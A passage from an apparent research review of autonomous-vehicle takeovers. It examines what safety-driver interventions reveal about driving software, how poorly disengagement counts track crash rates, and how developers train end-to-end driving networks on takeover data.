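with distances in metres and times in seconds. They then applied the model to the period before a takeover and asked how much looming there would have been if a person had been driving for the last second. Any looming above that is "excess looming".

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another, and closing at 2 metres per second. Looming is 0.05 per second, and the driver in the model would brake gently, at about 0.65 metres per second squared, which would reduce looming to about 0.039 after a second. If the assistance system doesn't brake, looming rises to about 0.053 instead, an excess of roughly 0.013. The researchers estimate that an excess of 0.01 raises the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, so this one would raise them by a little over a quarter.

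This is direct evidence that people tend to take over when a car approaches another vehicle less cautiously than they would, but the effect is small. A model that already included closing speed, looming and how quickly looming was changing ranked a moment before a takeover above an ordinary moment 75.6% of the time. Adding excess looming raised that to 76.5%. The human standard also comes from people who had just decided to intervene, who may brake harder than they would on an ordinary drive.

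### When the driver under supervision is human

The takeovers from Vay's trainee remote drivers show how much a safety driver intervenes when a person, rather than a machine, makes the driving decisions. Trainees said aloud what they intended to do, and the safety driver took over if a trainee departed from that plan, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation.

Hans and Adamy used video to sort the 183 takeovers by cause. Impatience with other road users or obstacles accounted for 38%, drifting out of the lane for 22% and braking too late for a sign or signal for 19%. Another 8% happened when a traffic light changed to red as the car approached.

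The late-braking cases show that a takeover can depend on timing alone. Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience caused 27 of them. In 25 of these, the trainee had seen the stop sign or traffic light and called it out. The safety driver knew that the trainee meant to stop but took over because the braking seemed inadequate. A more patient safety driver might have waited another half-second and seen whether the car would stop in time.

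Some of the traffic-light cases depended even more on opinion, since licensed drivers often disagree about what to do at a yellow light. In 10 of the 14, the safety driver thought the trainee had made the wrong decision, either by trying to cross or by braking too hard.

Hans and Adamy's percentages show that the takeover rate fell sharply with experience. In the three largest categories, trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience prompted a takeover about every 38 kilometres, compared with about every 290 kilometres for those with more. All 25 trainees contributed to the first figure, but only 18 drove in the range from 200 to 500 kilometres and 16 beyond that. If the weaker trainees were more likely to stop early, part of the improvement came from their leaving the sample.

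Takeovers still occurred among the more experienced trainees, so zero takeovers is an unrealistic benchmark for software. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the 183 takeovers were necessary.

### Vigilance and complacency

People who watch for rare events tend to get worse at it over time, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Complacency is a related problem in which people monitor a system less closely because it has worked well so far. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* describes the "irony of automation", in which drivers pay less attention and become less able to take back control as the system gets better.

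*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which each participant completed 16 trials with an automated driving system. More reliable automation raised participants' trust but lowered their situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening around the car. They trusted the system more when it raised false alarms than when it missed something, but they were more aware and more successful when it missed something. A driver might therefore keep trusting a car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't crossing, without staying alert.

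Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on workload as mixed, with only some studies showing that partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable level of it. The evidence that boredom explains missed takeovers is weaker than the evidence that misplaced expectations do.

Drivers who look away from the road need a different remedy from drivers who watch it but still fail to avoid a crash. A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect when the driver looks away, as Uber's safety driver did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It would not have flagged the 21 test-track drivers who were looking straight at the object they hit.

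A falling takeover rate can mean better software or less watchful drivers. Suppose a fleet's software creates 100 hazards in a million miles and the drivers catch 84 of them. A year later, over the same distance, the drivers make only 42 necessary takeovers. Either of two changes could produce this same log. If the software now creates 50 hazards and the drivers are as watchful as before, missed hazards have fallen from 16 to 8. If the software still creates 100 hazards and the drivers have become complacent, missed hazards have risen to 58.

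A company could distinguish the two by staging hazards, as the test-track researchers did, and counting how many its safety drivers catch. Repeating the test every few months would show whether they were catching fewer. But the drivers would soon learn to expect staged hazards. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so a test that drivers know about will overstate how well they perform.

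### Safety drivers and ordinary owners

Most of these experiments used ordinary drivers, and much of the road data comes from people in their own cars. Safety drivers differ from these drivers in their training and in what their employer asks of them. Dixit and colleagues describe Google's safety drivers as non-engineers who had to prove their skills in a rain simulator, a traffic circle and other test hazards. Google told them to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort.

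Owners may wait because they have paid for the system and want it to succeed, or act because they would also pay for the damage. In the braking experiment that Dixit and colleagues cite, people reacted about 0.27 seconds more slowly in cars they owned than in test cars. Dixit and colleagues expect takeovers to slow similarly once people own automated cars.

The biggest difference is that owners choose when to use the system. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 200 miles on motorways and every 10 miles downtown. An owner who uses it everywhere, driving 80 motorway miles for every 20 downtown, will take over about once every 42 miles. A neighbour with the same car who uses the system only on motorways will take over once every 200 miles. The neighbour's system looks nearly five times better only because of where it is used.

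Tesla owners report their takeovers of the company's supervised driving system on crowd-sourced websites, so the data also depend on which takeovers they choose to report. Enthusiasts may excuse a hesitant turn that another driver would log, and other owners may seek out a junction where the system fails because it makes a good video. The first bias lowers the reported takeover rate and the second raises it, but adding participants won't cancel them out if most participants are of the same kind. Independent testers who drive a fixed route remove the choice of road, but with a small team the results still depend on a few people's thresholds for taking over.

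A few drivers can also account for many of the takeovers in a large volunteer data set. In Wang and Zhou's main comparison of takeovers with uneventful driving, five of the 182 drivers accounted for 75 of the 308 takeovers. The association with excess looming remained when the researchers excluded those five. Wang and Zhou say they can't calculate a takeover rate per hour from their data because the clips don't record how much uneventful driving surrounded them. Crowd-sourced trackers that record miles avoid that problem but depend on owners to log uneventful drives as well as eventful ones.

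### How far people agree about the same clip

People watching the same encounter might disagree about whether the driver should have taken over. Wang and Zhou ran a small test of agreement on an easier question: what kind of situation each takeover belonged to, such as a turn, a lane change or ordinary following. Reviewers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched 79.4% of the time.

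Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa of 0.53 implies that chance agreement was about 56% and that the reviewers achieved only about half of the possible improvement over it. The researchers did not record who labelled which clip, so in some of the disagreements both labels may have come from the same reviewer.

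These reviewers were classifying a visible manoeuvre, with 20 seconds of video, the car's recorded signals and as much time as they wanted. Judging whether a takeover was justified is harder, because it depends on what would have happened next and how much risk is acceptable, so reviewers could easily agree less often about that.

Even at the level of agreement they achieved, one person's verdict has limited value. Suppose the question had a yes-or-no answer, and two equally accurate reviewers made independent mistakes. If they agreed 79.4% of the time, each would be right about 88% of the time. A single reviewer would then judge a driving system that was always right to be wrong in about one case in eight. A majority vote of three reviewers would be right about 96% of the time, but only if their mistakes were independent, and people often misread the same confusing scenes. A safety driver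 also has to decide alone, in a second or two, without a replay.

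## Takeover rates compared with crashes

Crashes are a natural check on takeover rates because people rarely disagree about whether two vehicles collided, though they often disagree about whether a takeover was justified. If takeover rates are a valid predictor of safety, a company with many takeovers in testing should later have more crashes than a company with few. The public record doesn't establish this, because it covers too few companies and because safety drivers prevented many of the crashes that takeovers are supposed to predict.

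### Crashes per disengagement

The most quoted figure is one crash for every 178 disengagements. Song and colleagues trace it to Favarò and colleagues, who used California reports from 2014 to 2017. Later writers have repeated it without the date or place. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of Chinese expressways, cites it as a general finding. The same paragraph mentions more than 160,000 disengagements and "over 100 accident reports", which suggests a ratio closer to one crash for every thousand or more disengagements.

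Other studies of overlapping data give very different ratios. Banerjee and colleagues had 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements, or one crash per 127 disengagements. The full data set that Boggs and colleagues started with had 159,840 disengagements and, according to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, 124 crashes, or about one per 1,290. But Apple and Uber filed about 147,000 of those disengagements. If other companies' cars had nearly all the crashes, the ratio without Apple and Uber would be about one per 100.

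The company figures behind the ratio of one in 127 show why it moves so much.

| Company, 2014 to 2016 | Disengagements | Crashes | Disengagements per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 464 | 25 | 19 |
| Cruise | 284 | 14 | 20 |
| Nissan | 135 | 1 | 135 |
| Delphi | 572 | 1 | 572 |
| Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Tesla combined | 3,869 | 0 | – |

(Uber had the remaining crash but reported no disengagements.) The four companies in the bottom row reported 73% of the disengagements but drove less than 2% of the miles. At Waymo's crash rate, they would have had about half a crash between them. The pooled ratio therefore combines disengagements from companies that reported many with crashes from companies that drove many miles.

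Even a ratio from a single company would be hard to interpret. In the invented example of the cautious and relaxed safety drivers, suppose every missed hazard ends in a crash. The cautious driver would have about 150 takeovers per crash and the relaxed driver about 4, with the same software on the same roads.

Some researchers still use such ratios to convert disengagements into crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) equates a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This assumes between 12.5 and 50 disengagements per accident. The ratio of 178 would instead give one accident every 10.7 million miles, and the ratio of 1,290 would give one every 77 million.

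These ratios also don't measure how often a disengagement ends in a crash. Banerjee and colleagues write that 42 of the disengagements led to accidents, but Song and colleagues say that only 23% of the crashes in Banerjee's data involved a disengagement. That would be about 10 crashes, or one for every 550 disengagements. Harris reports that none of the disengagements companies filed for 2016 resulted in an accident, although Banerjee and colleagues count 32 accidents for the same reporting year.

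Part of the confusion arises because California uses separate forms for crashes and disengagements. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) matched the two sets of reports by date, manufacturer and vehicle type. Some disengagements that preceded a crash appeared only in the crash reports. A takeover just before a collision is among the clearest cases of one required for safety, so these omissions raise doubts about how complete the disengagement reports were.

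### Crashes that involved a takeover

Song and colleagues examined 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the ADS had been driving. They turned each written account into an ordered list of events and analysed the lists with methods biologists use for genomes. A disengagement appeared in 24% of the crashes, and the event right after a disengagement was a collision 68% of the time.

Song and colleagues' sample contains only crashes, so it does not show that taking over is dangerous. A study of house fires alone would find that smoke alarms usually precede damage. In *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, reports no greater risk of accidents from disengagements. The two findings are compatible because most disengagements never lead to a crash and so are not in Song and colleagues' sample.

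It can also be hard to tell what a takeover contributed to a crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe a case in which a Waymo car in Mountain View was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle that was changing lanes hit the car from behind. The takeover may have caused the collision, or the car may have been about to brake just as hard on its own.

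Of the 114 crashes in *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020), 96 happened in automated mode, with no takeover, and 18 happened while control was passing to the human. Song and colleagues classify 62% of the crashes they studied as rear-end collisions, and the most characteristic sequence was a collision after the automated car had stopped. Takeovers rarely prevent such collisions, so a company's takeover count could fall to zero with little effect on its most common type of crash.

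In *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith divided California's records into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without one, and crashes without a disengagement. They used a nested logit model to estimate how different factors changed the odds of each outcome. They also fitted switching models, which use separate equations for events with and without a disengagement and allow for unrecorded factors, such as an awkward junction, that could make both disengagements and crashes more likely.

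In Khattak and colleagues' nested logit model, software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The researchers conclude that disengagements are part of how these cars stay safe. That is a fair description of cars with a human ready to take over, but the model's three outcomes don't include uneventful driving, so it can't show whether a car that disengages more often per mile also crashes more often per mile.

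Mileage is also a problem for studies that compare total disengagements with total crashes, because companies that drive more will have more of both, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between monthly crashes and monthly autonomous miles, and 0.98 between running totals. The second figure means very little, because running totals can only go up. There were also just ten crashes, nine of them Google's, and the monthly correlation for Google alone was 0.49.

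### Waymo and Cruise

Data from the two companies that drove the most in California conflict on whether takeover rates track crash rates. Between 2014 and 2016, Cruise reported about 65 times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo and about 59 times as many crashes. Based on those years alone, disengagements appear to predict crashes very well.

The relationship then disappeared. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reports that both companies had about one disengagement every 10,000 miles from December 2017 to November 2019. Yet for 2015 to 2019, Song and colleagues found 67 crashes per million miles for Cruise and 15 for Waymo. Removing Cruise's 14 early crashes would lower its figure only to about 59. Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco and Waymo in the suburbs to the south, so busier streets could explain much of the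 difference in crashes. If so, they should also have led to more takeovers for Cruise, unless its drivers or reporting rules differed from Waymo's.

Cruise's reported rate kept improving. The Robot Report gives the 2020 figures, EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* gives Cruise's 2022 miles and disengagements, and Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* covers both companies in 2023.

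| Year to November | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | 95,901 (9 disengagements) |
| 2023 | 17,311 (212 disengagements) | No disengagements in about 580,000 miles |

At its 2022 rate, Cruise would have expected about six disengagements in 2023, with about a 0.2% chance of having none. Something had therefore changed, whether the software, the routes or the definition of a reportable event. The nine events of 2022 are also open to interpretation. EnSilica, a chip designer, writes that eight were to prevent an accident, while Edge AI and Vision Alliance attributes four to poor driving by people nearby.

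On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before it showed the car dragging her. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

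One crash doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's. Edge AI and Vision Alliance counts it as the only major injury in nearly 4 million miles of driverless testing by all companies. The permit decision concerned Cruise's honesty as well as its software. But takeovers were unlikely to reveal this failure. A safety driver whose car had just hit somebody would almost certainly have kept it stationary, so the software would not have gone on to pull over.

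Cruise also had more ordinary problems that its disengagement rate did not reflect. In March 2023 one of its cars drove through caution tape at a closed junction and hit a fallen utility pole. That August, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. By then it was doing most of its testing without safety drivers. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of 3.27 million driverless test miles for the year, and Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024) attributes 63% of them, or about 2.1 million, to Cruise. That is more than three times the distance Cruise drove with safety drivers.

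### Tempe: a missed takeover

Uber's record was the opposite of Cruise's, with very frequent takeovers before a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, whom *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) describes as the first bystander killed by an autonomous vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and took the steering wheel only a fraction of a second before impact.

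That last-moment grab switched off the ADS, so the crash technically included a takeover, but it came too late to prevent the collision. Had the driver braked a few seconds earlier, Uber would have recorded one more intervention among many, probably with nothing to show that it had saved a life.

Days after the crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo (2019) reports that its cars in California averaged one disengagement every 5,595 miles in 2017. The two companies almost certainly defined these events differently, and Arizona's roads differ from California's, but a 430-fold gap is large enough that some of it probably reflected worse software at Uber. This is perhaps the best single case for treating takeover rates as a warning.

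The warning was not specific, though. A rate of one intervention every 13 miles could come mostly from clumsy braking or construction zones, so it doesn't identify a fault in how the software handled people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also can't show whether the safety driver would be watching. This driver's inattention is enough to explain the missed takeover, although a target for fewer interventions may encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over.

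### Pony.ai: a dangerous disengagement

In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. No other road user was involved. According to the California State Assembly's paper, a diagnostic function had mistaken a tiny rounding difference between two numbers for an error in the car's location. The automated driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

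The car was not lost, so the diagnostic had raised a false alarm, and the response to that alarm caused the crash. With a safety driver on board, the false alarm would probably have led to only a minor system-initiated takeover. Safety drivers in the early California reports took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after an alert, which would have left time to steer away from the divider.

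Safety drivers can make a serious software fault look harmless. A company might dismiss a hundred shutdowns triggered by failed diagnostics as nuisance alarms because its drivers handled every one. If it then removed the drivers without changing how the car responds to a failed diagnostic, each shutdown could cause a crash. To predict that, engineers would need to know what the car does by itself after a disengagement, which a count of disengagements doesn't show.

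Pony.ai corrected the code, and federal regulators agreed that the three affected vehicles could stay in use. The California DMV took away the company's driverless permit and later let it resume testing with a safety driver.

### Tesla: monitors and missing narratives

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat for most rides. A monitor in that seat can tell the car to stop but can't easily steer, so they may notice a problem in time and still have no good way to prevent a crash. This would make the number of interventions hard to compare with a conventional test fleet's.

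Interpreting a robotaxi crash requires knowing whether the safety monitor intervened and whether a remote operator was driving. Tesla withheld the narratives from its early federal reports on robotaxi crashes, so outsiders could not reliably establish either. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise a similar problem for privately owned Teslas, questioning how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Federal rules treat a system as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A driver may already have taken over by impact, so "engaged" alone doesn't show whether the driver took over too late or not at all.

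### Waymo without safety drivers

Once a company removes its safety drivers, its crash record no longer depends on how well they supervised. The best recent evidence of this kind comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

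Waymo must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas police databases contain only those of human drivers' crashes that somebody reported. To make the two records comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies' Level 4 cars, including those with safety drivers, 22% of crashes met or possibly met that standard.

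This requires judgment, and a stricter or looser reader would get a somewhat different figure. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes, which would make the human rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. The direction of the result seems secure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Waymo's takeover data was consistent with this advantage but could not have been used to predict its size. Its miles per disengagement rose from about 1,240 in 2015 to nearly 30,000 in 2020, as one would hope before a company removes its drivers. The trend then reversed, and IDTechEx, a market-research company, notes that Waymo dropped out of the top three in 2021 as it moved more of its testing into San Francisco. In 2023 its rate was still well below the 2020 peak and lower than Cruise's.

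The contacts that Waymo found by replaying takeovers in simulation were more informative than its takeover rate. Those contacts and Waymo's actual crashes around Phoenix suggested that other road users would cause most of its collisions and that its cars would seldom hit the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in driverless operation. But the replays covered only one area and an older version of the software, and they produced no forecast to check against the 68%.

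### Too few companies for a correlation

To test properly whether takeover rates predict crash rates, researchers would need each company's takeover rate in testing and its crash rate after it removed its safety drivers. Very few companies have driven far enough without safety drivers to provide a crash rate. With two companies, the correlation is always perfect, because a straight line fits any two points. With five companies, it would have to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and differences in cities, speeds and definitions could easily produce or conceal a relationship that strong.

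Companies also choose when to remove their safety drivers. A developer that needs a takeover every two miles won't send out empty cars, so the companies with the worst takeover rates never have a driverless crash record. The remaining companies may have fairly similar software, which makes any relationship between takeover rates and crashes harder to detect.

Using individual crashes instead of companies doesn't help much, because so few were the software's fault. Edge AI and Vision Alliance reports that California recorded 288 collisions in autonomous mode between 2019 and 2023, and attributes 22 of them to the driving system. In *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) found the autonomous vehicle at fault in 12% of an earlier set of crashes, some of which happened while the car was being driven manually. If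 the 22 crashes attributed to the driving system had all come from two equally safe companies that drove equal distances, chance alone would produce a split of 15 to 7 or more uneven about 13% of the time.

Crashes during testing are more plentiful but can be misleading. In the invented example, the cautious driver had about 13 times as many takeovers as the relaxed one and missed fewer than a third as many hazards. If companies differed mainly in how cautious their safety drivers were, those with more takeovers would have fewer crashes in testing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that frequent takeovers are a sign of safety.

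### The case for takeovers as a leading indicator

Zhao and colleagues state flatly that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and the evidence supports them on the raw rate. But a defender of takeovers can make a better argument that doesn't depend on a correlation between takeover rates and crashes across companies. A necessary takeover prevents a collision, near miss or violation that the same software would have in the same situation without a safety driver.

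Replaying takeovers in simulation also gives a way to estimate a driverless crash rate in advance. The estimate counts the crashes that happened during testing, plus those that takeovers prevented, minus any that takeovers caused. In the 14 months to November 2015, Google had nine crashes in 424,331 miles, or one every 47,000. The 13 takeovers that ended in contact in its simulated replays would bring the total to 22, or one every 19,000 miles, if none of them overlap with the nine crashes. On that count, leaving out the takeovers would understate the driverless crash rate by more than half.

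The extra events that takeovers provide are most useful when they share a cause, as in Waymo's replays of four right turns. Four crashes would have given its engineers the same information but caused more harm.

Minor events have been used before to anticipate serious ones. In *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Templeton estimates that human drivers have a minor knock every 100,000 miles, a police-reported accident every 500,000 and a fatality every 80 million. That is about 800 knocks, or 160 police-reported accidents, for each fatality. Takeovers, which are less serious still, could be used in the same way only if the number of takeovers per crash were reasonably stable. In the data for 2014 to 2016, that number ranged from 19 to 572 among the four companies that reported both disengagements and crashes.

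A reader commenting on Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* insisted that crashes are the only meaningful safety metric. Templeton replied that crashes are the strongest metric, but that developers can also record illegal lane changes, unintended drifting and moments when their car forces someone else to brake, and track how each relates to crashes. Takeovers sorted this way could be a useful leading indicator within one company, especially if it kept its safety drivers' instructions constant and checked for hazards the drivers missed. The company could test this by publishing a predicted crash rate before it removes its safety drivers and comparing it with the actual rate afterwards.

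## Training driving systems on takeovers

Developers also use takeovers to train the driving software. Many newer systems are end-to-end, which means a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. Engineers can't correct such a network by rewriting one rule, so they train it on more examples, and takeovers are an easy way to collect examples of bad driving.

A safety driver might take over when the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't crossing, then bring it back up to speed. The takeover suggests that the driver found the preceding seconds unacceptable, and the log of the driver's actions afterward demonstrates the correction. The miles without a takeover beforehand are weak evidence that the car was driving acceptably. Training methods differ in which of these signals they use and how much they trust the driver.

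### Why copying human driving is not enough

The simplest way to train the network is imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce what people did in recorded drives. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. If the network steers slightly too close to the kerb, its input is a view that rarely appears in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from familiar situations.

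Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly these errors can compound. Suppose a drive has T steps, each costing at most 1, and the network picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet. Then

cost of network ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

The square appears because a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it. A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 600 steps. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the bound allows 36 units of extra cost, compared with 0.06 if errors didn't compound.

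Their answer was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network learns from the expert's driving and then drives by itself, while the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action they would have chosen. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains the network on everything and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting networks satisfies

cost of network ≤ cost of expert + uTε_N + a constant.

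ε_N is the error of the best possible network on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can leave the car in a situation the expert cannot recover from, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For a test car, u depends on how much a prompt takeover can correct.

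Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A controller trained to copy a person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a second game, a controller that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed what to do right next to one.

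### When the human decides to step in

In DAgger, people say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to them, or responds only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes their answers worse and can be unsafe. Their version is much closer to what a safety driver does. The human watches the network drive, takes over when the car enters a dangerous state, and keeps full control until it is safe again.

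HG-DAgger adds only the human's actions during takeovers to the training data and discards the network's own driving. The update is ordinary imitation, which typically minimizes the average of

(network's action − human's action)².

The method assumes that people notice danger in time and respond to it well. Kelly and colleagues say it doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't quickly recognize and respond to an unsafe situation.

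"HG-DAgger: Interactive Imitation Learning with Human Experts" describes training networks to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, starting with 10,000 examples of human driving and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the network trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger network collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger network did neither. The published rates imply that the first two networks each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference in collisions means very little.

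Kelly and colleagues used human takeovers to help locate a boundary between safer and riskier states, at least for one simple task. They trained several networks together and used the networks' disagreement as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, drives that started in states above the threshold had 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 for those that started below it.

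Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a network retrained without data from its own driving may change its behaviour a great deal and start making different mistakes. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of data but draws half of each training batch from the human's corrections. If the human was in control 5% of the time, each human example counts 19 times as much as one of the network's own.

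Mandlekar and colleagues designed this method for robot arms. They assumed that people step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, and then hand back control. On two simulated tasks, robots trained this way did better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstration data. But the network also learns, with a lower weight, to repeat what it was doing just before each intervention.

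Expert intervention learning, by Spencer and colleagues, treats actions that led to a takeover as mistakes. It trains a network to score each possible action, penalizing it when an action the human tolerated scores below a fixed level, when an action that led to a takeover scores above that level, or when the human's correction scores below the alternatives. The method assumes that a person has one consistent standard for what is good enough. Mandlekar and colleagues note that it also requires a fixed list of actions to choose from.

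Proxy value propagation sets its targets directly. Its loss for an intervention is

(value of human's action − 1)² + (value of network's action + 1)²,

and a standard reinforcement-learning update then spreads these values to earlier states. This assumes that the human's action is always better than the one it replaced.

RLIF drops that assumption. It gives the network a reward of −1 when a human intervenes and 0 otherwise, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. A clumsy correction does little harm because the network doesn't have to copy it. But RLIF relies on people intervening when a clearly better action is available. In the *Q-OIL* study of eight people, the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened.

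*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared several of these methods by having a real person supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. Each supervised method was trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Share of steps driven by the human | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation (20,000 human steps) | 100% | 0% |
| Expert intervention learning | 69% | 1% |
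| Intervention-weighted regression | 52% | 23% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

The researchers' own method scored best, but the others might have caught up with more training. Intervention-weighted regression's low score is unsurprising, since a car in traffic has no equivalent of the coffee pod.

### Preference learning

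Since 2025, much of the research has moved to preference learning, a technique from the training of language models in which people pick the better of two answers. A takeover supplies a similar pair. The human's action, a⁺, is the preferred one and the network's action, a⁻, is the rejected one. Cai and colleagues minimize

−log σ(β log π(a⁺) − β log π(a⁻)),

where π is the probability that the network gives to an action, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the network makes the human's action more likely relative to its own. Plain imitation also raises the probability of the human's action, but it doesn't specifically push down the mistake.

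Cai and colleagues' system also shows the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action, so the supervisor can step in before anything goes wrong. But the network then never reaches the dangerous states and gets no training in them, so the researchers also apply each preference to several predicted future states.

This assumes that the same correction would still be right a moment later. A longer horizon covers more of the states the network is likely to reach, but makes the reused labels less accurate. The best horizon in the driving task was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

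Tests of the method's individual parts also used a trained network in place of the human supervisor. The full method had a success rate of 81%, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for preferences alone. Replacing the rejected actions with random ones reduced the full method's success rate to 38%, so it mattered which mistake the supervisor had interrupted.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied preference learning to end-to-end driving from camera images. The supervisor was a program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the network's by more than a fixed amount. The network first learned to imitate the program's corrections and then trained on preference pairs.

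After four rounds, the network completed 41% of test routes on time and without violations, up from 25%. In a separate comparison of training strategies, imitation alone raised that share to 30%, preferences alone to 33% and the combination to 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation doesn't suppress bad actions, while preferences work poorly if the network can't yet produce good ones.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a driving network react earlier. The network describes its next action in words before it plans a path. When the supervising program took over, the researchers labelled the preceding second with a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". They had no corrected path for that second, so they trained only the network's descriptions and relied on the connection it had learned between words and driving. They then trained the network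 in simplified reconstructions of the takeovers, rewarding it for staying close to the program's path and penalizing collisions.

After three rounds, the car succeeded on 74% of routes, up from 65%. The warnings themselves barely changed the success rate, but they raised the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, which suggests the car was keeping a larger margin. Training worked best when only about a fifth of the examples came from takeovers and the moments before them. Results were worst when all the examples were takeover-related, presumably because the network began to forget ordinary driving.

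These supervising programs never get bored or uncomfortable, and their thresholds don't change. The experiments are good tests of the algorithms, but they can't show how well the methods work with real safety drivers.

### Training on real takeovers

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the vehicles' end-to-end system, and each vehicle automatically saved the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. About 36% of the raw takeovers involved navigation, such as missing a turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles. The researchers kept 11,162 takeovers after removing faulty recordings.

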